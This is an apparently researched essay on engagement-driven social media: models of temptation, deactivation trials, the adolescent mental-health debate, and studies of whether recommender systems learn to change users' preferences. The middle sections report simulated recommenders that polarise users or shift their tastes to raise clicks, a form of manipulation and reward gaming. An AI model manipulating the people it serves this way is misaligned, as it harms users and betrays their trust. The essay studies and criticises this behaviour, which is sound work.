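*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. When a guest empties a bowl of potato chips, the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. In the paper's model, the platform aims to make its users happy and goes wrong only because it infers what they want from what they do.

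Two selves share each user. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self, who moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability $q$, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Until then an item is worth $\bar v$ on average. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The expected number of items viewed, $T$, and the expected net benefit to the reflective self, $S$, are:

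$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the user wanted, and the second covers the scrolling after that. If $E[S]$ is negative, the reflective self never opens the app.

Suppose $W=1$, $\bar v=1.5$ and $q=0.9$, so the user wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The platform then tries more and more tempting content, which raises $p$ and changes nothing else:

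| Chance that an item triggers the impulsive self | Average items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Engagement peaks at 15 items, the point at which the user gets nothing out of the visit. Kleinberg and his coauthors prove that this happens whatever the starting values, as long as only temptation changes. If temptation increases any further, the user quits altogether, which fits the familiar case of a very heavy user announcing that they are deleting their account.

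The platform can't detect the problem from session length. If it had instead found posts that stayed interesting for longer, with $q$ at 14/15 and no impulsive viewing, sessions would also have averaged 15 items, and the user's net benefit would have been 7.5.

Tempting content is often also more enjoyable, and when it is, some temptation is good for users in the model, though maximising engagement still leaves them with no net benefit. That result also assumes, generously, that users correctly foresee how long they will stay. People who underestimate it will keep opening an app that leaves them worse off. The model also takes as given that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, but someone who enjoyed an evening of videos and feels guilty mostly because of newspaper articles might disagree.

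### What happens when people stop

The DSM-5, the standard American psychiatric manual, recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Economists use a definition that is easier to test, under which a product is addictive if using it now makes people want it more later (habit formation) and they use it more than they would have chosen in advance (a self-control problem).

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested for habit formation and self-control problems in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To detect habit formation, they paid a random group \$2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day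 less than the control group, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. The habit had weakened but was returning, and about a fifth of the original reduction remained after about a month.

To detect self-control problems, the researchers offered a separately randomised group an optional tool for setting daily limits that, in most cases, users could not immediately override. 78% set limits that constrained them and kept them into the final weeks, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Participants would have paid \$4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks, though people who had no trouble stopping would hardly want it.

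The economists fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is less certain than the 22 minutes because it depends on assumptions about how habits build up. The 48 minutes is also an average. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

Much of the enthusiasm probably arose because the experimenters had walked everyone through choosing a limit. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on Instagram's reminder to take a break, which users had to find for themselves. A former Meta data scientist told an Oakland jury in August that the company had rejected a proposal to turn the reminder on by default because of its effect on core metrics.

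People can use something too much and still be better off for having it. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about \$20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform is worth between \$50 billion and over \$300 billion a year to its American users. Those estimates are based on how much money people would need to be paid to give up a platform, which is a slightly odd measure of its value when they may be hooked on it.

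Measuring mood is a more direct test. In 2018 Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family, and improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after the deactivation ended, they were still using Facebook's mobile app 22% less than the control group. In the 2020 experiment the payments also raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from zero. The last survey came as the payments ended, so the experiment did not measure how long the better concentration lasted.

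*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, much larger randomised trial, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. About a quarter were paid to leave for six weeks. The rest left for only the first week, so the trial measures the effect of five extra weeks away. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD for those who left Instagram. By comparison, the average psychological treatment, such as a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, improves well-being by about 0.27 SD.

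The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) stressed that the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. This is true, but the adjustment covered 61 outcomes, most of them about politics. Someone interested only in mood from the start can reasonably use the unadjusted result, which has a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.07 SD and suggests that the effect is small but probably real. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram (0.111 SD), although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

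These people kept using other social media, however. Phone tracking showed that those who gave up Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and those who gave up Facebook spent about three-quarters of it on them. If TikTok and Instagram are equally bad for someone, swapping one for the other will show no effect. The final survey was also taken just as the accounts came back and asked about the previous four weeks, so people were mostly describing life without the app rather than their return to it.

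A broader restriction had a bigger effect. In 2025 Noah Castelo and colleagues reported on 467 volunteers who agreed to block mobile internet on their phones for two weeks while keeping calls and texts. Symptoms of poor mental health improved by about half a standard deviation. When the block ended, daily screen time rose most of the way back to its earlier level. The group that had waited then began its own block, which left no control group for judging how long the benefit lasted. The volunteers had also signed up because they wanted to cut down, and they knew which treatment they were getting.

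### Meta's own deactivation study

Meta raised this last objection about its own research. Carrier Management (2025) reported on a court filing by American school districts that describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work, although a staff researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee compared keeping quiet to the conduct of tobacco companies.

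Meta says it stopped the research because the method was flawed. IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* quotes its spokesman Andy Stone, who said the pilot showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. The objection has some force, since participants in every deactivation study know that they have deactivated. But people who believe Facebook is making them miserable may be right, and a larger study could have recruited people who thought otherwise.

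Project Mercury's findings point the same way as the published trials, but without a sample size or an effect in standard deviations, they can't change anyone's estimate much. The underlying documents were not public when the filing appeared. The episode matters more to the question of whether harms can be corrected, because the company best able to measure a harm could also decide on its own to stop measuring it.

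### When everyone joins at once

Someone who leaves Facebook still lives among people who use it. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin avoided this problem in a 2022 paper by studying Facebook's first two years, when it opened to one American college after another. They compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, mostly through symptoms of depression, and more students said that poor mental health was hurting their academic work. The most likely mechanism was unfavourable comparison with other students. Facebook never left these colleges, so the study could not test whether the harm would have faded if it had.

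Facebook had no news feed at the time, let alone one that software ranked for engagement. The study is among the best evidence that social media can harm young people, and it is also evidence that this can happen without AI. Since then, ranking may well have made users' comparisons with others more harmful, or made them milder by replacing posts about classmates' parties with strangers' cooking videos.

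In 2023 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If everyone else stayed, the average was \$59 for TikTok and \$47 for Instagram. The researchers then asked about a deactivation that would cover most students at their university, themselves included. On average, students would have paid \$28 for this to happen on TikTok and \$10 on Instagram. Much of the money they wanted for leaving alone was compensation for being absent while their peers stayed.

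The study measured valuations and did not track how students felt or what they used afterwards. Students may also misjudge a world without TikTok, which few of them remember. If their valuations are roughly right, though, the apps have a mild form of lock-in, because every user who stays makes it harder for the others to leave. People should be able to undo this by agreement. More than 145,000 American families have signed the Wait Until 8th pledge to withhold smartphones until the end of eighth grade, and a pledge takes effect only when ten families from the same grade and school have signed.

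### The dispute over adolescents

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, thinks the harm to teenagers is far greater than the adult trials suggest. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he argued that in the early 2010s smartphones replaced a childhood of play and face-to-face friendship, reduced children's sleep and concentration, and so caused the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety that began around the same time. NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment* explains that he and his colleague Zachary Rausch now ask separately whether ordinary use is safe for an individual child and whether phones and social media caused the historical rise. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) present seven lines of evidence on safety and conclude that the harm is large enough to show up in whole populations.

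The best-known evidence against Haidt comes from Amy Orben and the Oxford psychologist Andrew Przybylski. In 2019 they analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, not much more than eating potatoes did. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that this lumped television together with Instagram and boys together with girls. For social media use among girls, they put the correlation with poor mental health at 0.15 to 0.20.

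The two sides are closer than these figures make them look. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, and a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to 4%. The estimates therefore differ tenfold in variation explained but only about threefold in correlation. At a correlation of 0.20, a girl whose use is one standard deviation above average would be expected to have symptoms 0.2 standard deviations worse than average. Haidt also cites a large British study in which nearly 40% of fourteen-year-old girls who spent over five hours a day on social media showed signs of depression, roughly three times the share among light users.

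Neither figure shows what causes what. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, made this her main criticism of Haidt's book in a 2024 *Nature* review. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he describes and found a mixture of null, small and inconsistent ones. She argued that any association may arise because young people who are already struggling use social media more, or differently.

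Randomised trials have tested whether using less social media improves mental health, but meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have reached different conclusions. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Johannes Thrul and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments in 2025. They found that breaks shorter than a week made people feel worse, while longer ones made them feel better by about 0.16 standard deviations. This would be expected if people go through something like withdrawal, but the researchers chose the one-week cutoff after the results were known.

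Two other meta-analyses from 2025 also differ. Laura Lemahieu and colleagues pooled ten trials of complete abstinence, with about 4,700 participants, and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues pooled 32 trials, including some in which people only cut down, and found a benefit of about 0.17 standard deviations. Cutting down may work better than quitting because people keep the useful part. Small trials are also more likely to be published if their results are positive, which would inflate the second estimate. Nearly all the participants were adults or university students, so the trials provide only indirect evidence about thirteen-year-olds.

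Haidt has the stronger argument on safety for some users. The trials and the college study support a small average harm, apparently larger for young women on Instagram, and parents don't usually demand proof of a large effect before they worry about a product. His historical claim is much weaker. Between 2008 and 2022, psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 SD. Leaving Instagram for five weeks improved that age group's mood by about 17% of that amount, but Allcott and colleagues warn that this doesn't show how much of the rise Instagram caused, since a whole generation adopting it over fifteen years may have quite different effects. In 2023, Matti Vuorre and Przybylski compared Facebook's spread across 72 countries with national well-being and found no sign of widespread harm. Haidt replies that no rival theory explains why teenagers' mental health worsened in several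 countries at about the same time. He may be right, but the weakness of other theories does little to establish his own.

### Effects that begin in childhood

An adult who deactivates Facebook goes back to habits formed before they joined. A fourteen-year-old who has had a phone since the age of nine may have no such habits to go back to. If years of scrolling displaced sleep, or practice at making friends in person, a month away would not restore what was lost. A deactivation study could then find almost no effect even if the damage were severe. The adult studies would also miss any period in which a developing brain is unusually sensitive.

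Social media may affect young people more at some ages than at others. In 2022, Orben, Przybylski and colleagues found in British data on 17,409 people aged 10 to 21 that heavier social media use predicted slightly lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged around 11 to 13, for boys aged around 14 to 15, and for both at around 19. Lower life satisfaction also predicted heavier use later, so the influence may run both ways.

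Studies that follow the same children over time have since produced conflicting results. Jason Nagata and colleagues tracked nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. They reported in 2025 that when a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms were slightly higher a year later. A rise in symptoms did not predict a later rise in use. But researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression. Both studies were observational and relied on children's own estimates of their time online.

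Compulsive use may be a better indicator of risk than screen time. In a 2025 study, Yunyu Xiao and colleagues asked 4,285 American children whether they felt unable to stop using social media or became upset when they couldn't use it. Those whose compulsive use was high or rising over several years were two to three times as likely to report suicidal behaviour or thoughts as those whose compulsive use stayed low. Total screen time at the start did not predict either. This is consistent with *Digital Addiction*, in which a minority has most of the trouble. The study doesn't show that the apps caused the distress, since children who are already distressed may be more likely to use them compulsively.

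None of these studies has followed children into adult life. In 2025, Tara Thiagarajan and colleagues instead surveyed over 100,000 people aged 18 to 24 and found worse mental health among those who had got a smartphone before 13. But families that give a child a phone at eight differ from those that wait, and a survey taken ten years later can't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of the phone.

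Television offers better evidence that the effects of early exposure can last, because it reached different places at different times for reasons that had little to do with the children there. Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2008 that American children who had television before starting school did no worse on tests as teenagers, and perhaps very slightly better. In Italy, Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei compared towns that received Silvio Berlusconi's entertainment channels early with similar towns that got them a few years later. People who grew up with the channels did worse on tests of literacy and numeracy as adults. The lasting effects of childhood exposure to a medium therefore seem to depend a good deal on its content.

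In January 2026 Orben and colleagues announced a randomised trial for the age group in dispute, with around 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 in the English city of Bradford. It restricts social media for whole year groups so that pupils are not cut off from friends who are still online. The restriction lasts about six weeks, so the trial cannot show whether a phone-based childhood changes people as adults. That would require restricting social media for years and following up with the same people in their twenties.

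## Whether recommender systems have a reason to change their users

A feed can keep a teenager awake until two in the morning without changing what she wants. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that software designed to maximise clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to look for items the user already likes to click on. People with extreme political views, he wrote, tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so the software learns to make its users more extreme. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

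Predictability helps because the software chooses what to show. Suppose one user clicks on half the posts about any topic, and another clicks on every post about football and ignores everything else. The football fan likes far less of what the platform offers, but a feed that shows her only football gets twice as many clicks. (A user who predictably clicks on nothing is no use at all, so what really matters is the click rate on the best available item.)

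A recommender system has a reason, or an incentive, to change its users only in the sense that changing them would raise the score its training maximises. The software can have this incentive without having wishes or any idea of what a person is. The incentive doesn't show that training ever finds a way to change users, or that such changes have already damaged politics. Russell's argument supports the claim that the incentive exists much better than it supports the claim of political damage.

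### Ten rounds with one user

An invented example shows where the incentive comes from. A system shows a user one item in each of ten rounds. The user clicks on ordinary items 50% of the time. The user clicks on provocative items only 40% of the time at first, but after three showings develops a taste for them and clicks 80% of the time.

A system that looks one step ahead compares 50% with 40% and shows an ordinary item in every round, for an expected total of 5.0 clicks. A system that plans ahead can do better by showing provocative items throughout:

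$$3\times 0.4+7\times 0.8=6.8$$

The plan loses a total of 0.3 clicks over the first three rounds and gains 0.3 in every round after that, so it breaks even in round four and is ahead from round five onwards.

Planning of this kind usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. Engineers set the weight of later rewards with a discount factor, $\gamma$, so that a click $t$ rounds from now counts as $\gamma^t$ of a click today. In the example, changing the user yields more discounted reward if $\gamma$ is above about 0.64. Long-horizon optimisation means setting $\gamma$ high and rewarding results over many future interactions.

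If the initial click rate on provocative items is 55% instead of 40%, the short-sighted system shows them from the start, because 55% is more than 50%, and it gets 3 × 0.55 + 7 × 0.8 = 7.25 clicks. The user changes just as much as before, although nothing in the system's training rewarded the change. Making a system short-sighted therefore protects users only when changing them means fewer clicks at first.

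A jump from 40% to 80% is much larger than a few posts are likely to achieve. With ten rounds, the later click rate has to exceed about 54% for the original plan to produce a net gain in clicks. With a thousand rounds it has to exceed only 50.03%, so for people who use an app for years, even a tiny change would make up for the clicks lost early on, as long as it lasted. The calculation would be the same if the provocative items were the opening episodes of a slow but excellent drama, so it doesn't distinguish manipulation from helping someone acquire a taste.

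### Incentives that training hides or reveals

An incentive can exist without any system acting on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the learning algorithm would not find it even with unlimited training. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Its users may become easier to predict because the recommender changed their interests or because the less predictable people left.

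The researchers built two tests so simple that an algorithm with access to the incentive would almost certainly act on it. In one, the software plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point now but subtracts a full point in the next round, so constant defection earns −0.5 a round and constant cooperation earns 0. They set the discount factor to zero, so that future rewards didn't count. This should make the software defect every time, and with their basic training method it nearly always did.

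They then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better, so they spread. In large populations the software often came to cooperate, even though each copy's own training still ignored the future. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action, also cooperated most of the time in three of five runs, without any selection between copies. Setting the weight on future rewards to zero is evidently not enough to guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

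Companies do something similar by hand when they test several versions of a feed for weeks and keep the one that users return to most. Each version may predict only the next click, but the company selects among them based on later results. The comparison is loose because a company chooses among versions its engineers have thought of, so it is less likely to find an elaborate strategy, though it could easily end up with a crude one.

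Krueger and colleagues simulated a more realistic case, a news site on which seeing a topic at the top of the page always made users more interested in it, and users who disliked the top story became less likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Only recommenders with an accuracy above 60% showed the extra shift in interests. This suggests that weaker systems may not respond to an incentive that better ones do, so reassuring results from older software are weak evidence about newer systems.

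The researchers stress that they built the possibility of changing users into the simulation. They found that the software exploited it more under a different training method. They also tried to prevent this by moving each copy of the software to a different environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in both simple tests but failed on the simulated news site.

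### A recommender that polarises simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) looked for the strategy Russell had described. They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about the federal government. The system never observes her opinions, but they affect its future rewards. If articles can change her opinions, the system's choice of article also affects those rewards by changing what she thinks.

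Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for cases where a system can learn to exploit this route. Their test for whether a system is doing so compares its recommendations with those the same training would have produced if recommendations could not change anyone's preferences. The definition is clear, but nobody can observe that hypothetical case to check a real platform.

The researchers could check a simulated recommender. It made 30 recommendations to each of five users, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One user, a strong left-winger, began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on anything else. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. The researchers based this effect on evidence that exposure to the other side can increase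 polarisation, and say they simplified the effect a great deal.

The Q-learning recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested what the user liked. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, who could not become polarised in the simulation, got centrist articles. The recommender used the same strategy on users it had not been trained on.

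The researchers compared this with a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck to whichever source had done best, and it earned about as much. They find this worrying because training repeatedly arrived at the harmful strategy even though a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. The comparison also suggests that a company could forbid tampering and still earn nearly as much. The simulation shows that software can find the harmful strategy if people respond as assumed, but it provides no evidence that they do.

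### Estimating the change before release

Ideally, a company would know how a new recommender will change people before releasing it. Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, proposed a way to predict this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Engineers train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can infer their preferences at each step. They then simulate how those preferences would develop under the new recommender.

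The researchers also needed a way to decide which changes are suspicious. They picked two reference points they somewhat trusted, without trying to define a bad change. One is the preferences a user started with. The other, their stand-in for natural change, is the preferences the same user would have developed under a feed that chose items at random. A recommender scores well if the items its users choose are ones they would also have valued with one of these two sets of preferences.

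They tested the method on simulated users who gradually adopted whatever preferences the feed could satisfy more easily. With certain preferences, users chose less randomly, so a system could raise engagement by moving people towards them. The researchers trained recommenders with and without a penalty for departing from the two reference points:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' initial preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
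|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31% and moved nearly all users towards the same preferences. Judged by the users' original preferences, the benefit to them was slightly negative. The short-sighted system moved them in the same direction but less far, much as in the second version of the ten-round example.

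The penalty worked, but engagement under the planning system fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, though an executive whose bonus depends on engagement might disagree.

On a real platform, engineers would have only the neural network's estimates to judge a system by, and in the simulation these overrated the harmful system. When the researchers trained an unpenalised planner entirely on the network's predictions, its estimated combined score on the three measures was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. The estimates still ranked the penalised system well above it. The researchers had chosen a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they wrote that the extent of such influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

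### What the companies' systems optimise

In April 2021, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff asked for that measurement in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell described, but was surprised by the claim that existing systems already did. He expected any gain from making people more predictable to be too small to distinguish from noise, and smaller than the gain from showing people what they already liked. He also pointed out that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel may lead to many more clicks without changing what that person wants.

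The point about noise is only partly right. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 51% click rate from a 50% one takes about 39,000 users in each group, which is a small experiment for a large platform. But the engineers running that experiment would already know which change they were looking for, whereas a learning algorithm has to work out which of the thousands of posts a user saw last month made her click today.

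Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, made a broader criticism the same year. He thought that plausible stories about technologies with billions of users were barely better than guesses, and that even mediocre data should outweigh them. He said he didn't know whether recommenders were safe, and he objected to the confidence of people who had no better evidence than he did. He was much more willing to believe that people could eventually build AI that persuades on purpose.

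A common reply to Russell, that commercial recommenders only predict immediate engagement and so have no reason to change their users for later gain, was already no longer true in general when Freitas-Groff asked his question. It had been largely true for a long time, and it still describes much of the industry, including X.

Facebook engineers reported in 2018 that using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send had increased activity. In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described a YouTube recommender that learned from later viewing as well as the next click. According to a *New York Times* report by Kevin Roose, Chen said in a talk that year that the system had raised views by nearly 1% and that such systems could "lead the users toward a different state". YouTube confirmed that it used the system but said the system made recommendations more accurate by reducing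 a bias towards popular videos.

Chen's remark is the closest thing to an admission in the public record, but it supports only a limited conclusion, since the different state Chen mentions might just be a new interest in woodworking. The published system also added up rewards over only four to ten hours, which is long enough to keep someone watching videos all evening but hardly long enough to change their politics.

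Later systems optimised over longer periods. In 2023 Qingpeng Cai and colleagues described a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, that trains directly on how soon users come back. The same year, researchers at Spotify reported that they had improved podcast recommendations by optimising for listening over months. They said the industry usually relied on short-term measures, so their paper is also evidence that most systems did not optimise over such long periods.

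By 2026, companies have documented the conditions under which a recommender system can have an incentive to change its users, including, in a few systems, training on results from weeks or months later. None of these papers compares users' preferences under long-horizon and short-sighted systems, so a rise in return visits could come from altered preferences or from better podcasts.

### Evidence from real people

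Recommendations can change what people say they like, at least briefly. In 2013 Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people made-up predictions of how much they would enjoy a television programme, and people's own ratings moved towards the predictions. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports a similar laboratory result for music. Before each song, one of three systems predicted whether the participant would like it. The systems were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, and participants learned to trust the more accurate ones more. The predictions influenced how much people liked the songs, and predictions of dislike had more influence when they came from a system people trusted.

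These experiments tested the effect of a label over minutes, whereas Russell's argument concerns the effect of a long sequence of choices about what to show. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes that process as a loop in which what users engage with affects what the software shows them, which affects what they think, which affects what they engage with next. Researchers have found evidence for each of these effects, which are often small, but the studies measured different things on different platforms. Stray and colleagues therefore do not think the combined results are evidence for a complete loop.

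They suggest experiments for researchers worried that a video platform promotes violent extremism. The researchers could first build software that rates how extreme each video is. A browser extension could then secretly play extreme videos in the background for some users, to measure how much their recommendations change. In a separate experiment, researchers would add extreme videos to people's feeds and survey those people about their sympathy for political violence. This would be good evidence, but an ethics committee might question showing people videos that could make them more extreme.

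Even a complete feedback loop would not necessarily keep changing people indefinitely. People have limited time and other sources of information, and platforms often force some variety into a feed, so Stray and colleagues expect any change to level off eventually. Nobody knows how far people would have moved by then. Stray and colleagues also warn that some effects may build up over years and be hard to observe.

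Users may resist too. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations so that their opinions don't drift too far. It draws on surveys in which users say they respond strategically to recommendations, and on the theory that opinions tend to return to a baseline after being disturbed. If they do, a system gains less by changing people, though in the ten-round example a change had to last only two rounds to be worthwhile for the system. The theory also assumes that people can cut back on recommended content, which is difficult on an app that offers little else.

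A study republished by HackerNoon looked for a lasting effect in the records of more than 50,000 Amazon customers. It estimated how hard it was for customers to change their preferences within the recommender system, and found that this became harder over time. But the way it calculated this difficulty skewed the sample, so the result may not apply to Amazon's customers in general. The study was also observational and did not establish whether the recommendations changed anyone's tastes.

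The second step, from predicting behaviour to changing it, rests on a sound argument about incentives, simulations that assume users respond to what they are shown, and experiments on brief changes in real users. That is enough to justify a proper test. Any company with both kinds of recommender could randomly assign users to them and periodically ask those users what they want to see and why.

### Which preferences should count

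If a company ran that test, found that its recommender was changing people, and wanted to stop, it would first have to decide which changes were bad. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard this is with a simple example. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates the idea and rates being shown them at −100. One exposure makes him a believer, and he then rates each further exposure at +100.

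If the system scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, the first exposure scores −100 and the next nine score 100 each, for a total of 800. Leaving him alone scores 0, so the best strategy is to convert him. By the standards Bob started with, the same ten exposures score −1,000. The paper argues that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks effectively use the first method, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. It makes a similar argument about language models trained on user feedback.

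Scoring everything by the user's initial preferences would protect Bob, but it would fail other people. The paper describes a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the preferences of Charlie, who currently approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage these patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Kasirzadeh and Evans give a milder example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed but keeps getting recommendations based on an old model of his tastes. Scoring by initial preferences would also keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already was one when the system first assessed him.

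The 2024 paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either rewards some influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations. Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. The mathematics alone can't determine whether influence is acceptable, because the same numbers can also describe influence that seems welcome. If the example involved a four-year-old and vegetables instead of Bob and conspiracy theories, most parents would choose the option that scores 800.

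Natural change, the standard used in the 2022 paper, is also not fully neutral. A random feed influences people too, and people don't form their tastes by watching videos at random. The standard is still a reasonable way to flag unusual changes, which is about all the paper claimed for it.

A more modest aim is to remove the system's incentive to change people without requiring it to keep them the same. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this because they think people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument. In that spirit, Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining several models. The one representing the user's interests would not plan ahead, but others could plan on behalf of creators or society. This might prevent deliberate-looking strategies like the three-phase one. It would not reduce the side effects of a short-sighted system, and someone would have to decide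 what society wanted.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply in *Constructive Alignment* that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal, whichever preferences a designer picks. They review decades of research in psychology and economics suggesting that people form many of their preferences by acting, using tools and even answering questions about what they want. Because AI systems will take part in this process anyway, Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences develop. They argue, for example, that people should endorse the changes on reflection, and that the changes should rest on accurate beliefs and leave people more able to act for themselves.

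Their most useful idea is that preferences come in layers, from passing urges through practical goals to a person's identity and values. A recovering gambler who lingers on betting videos has both an urge to gamble and a commitment to stop. A designer who favours the commitment doesn't have to choose between the gambler's past and future selves. Bob's case is harder, because after his conversion he may sincerely endorse his new beliefs on reflection.

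Requiring beliefs to be accurate would resolve Bob's case, but somebody would need the authority to judge what is accurate. A company or government with that authority could use it to shape preferences for its own benefit. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose. Voters can at least find out what is in a school curriculum and campaign to change it. They could challenge a feed in the same way only if its operator measured how it changes people and published the results.

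## Experiments on social media feeds and political attitudes

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them, to test whether people pick up emotions from their friends' posts as they do in person. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the experiment at Cornell University.

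Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. For some users, it hid each positive post with a probability between 10% and 90% every time they loaded the feed. For others, it hid negative posts in the same way. For control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. Among users who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts was 0.1 percentage points lower, and the share of negative words was slightly higher. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

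None of these effects was larger than 0.02 SD. Participants wrote just under 200 words each during the week, so the largest effect was about one fewer positive word for every five people. The software would also have counted "not happy" as positive, and nobody asked the participants how they felt. Hiding positive posts reduced the total number of words people wrote by about 3%, which would probably matter more to a company that depends on users' posts.

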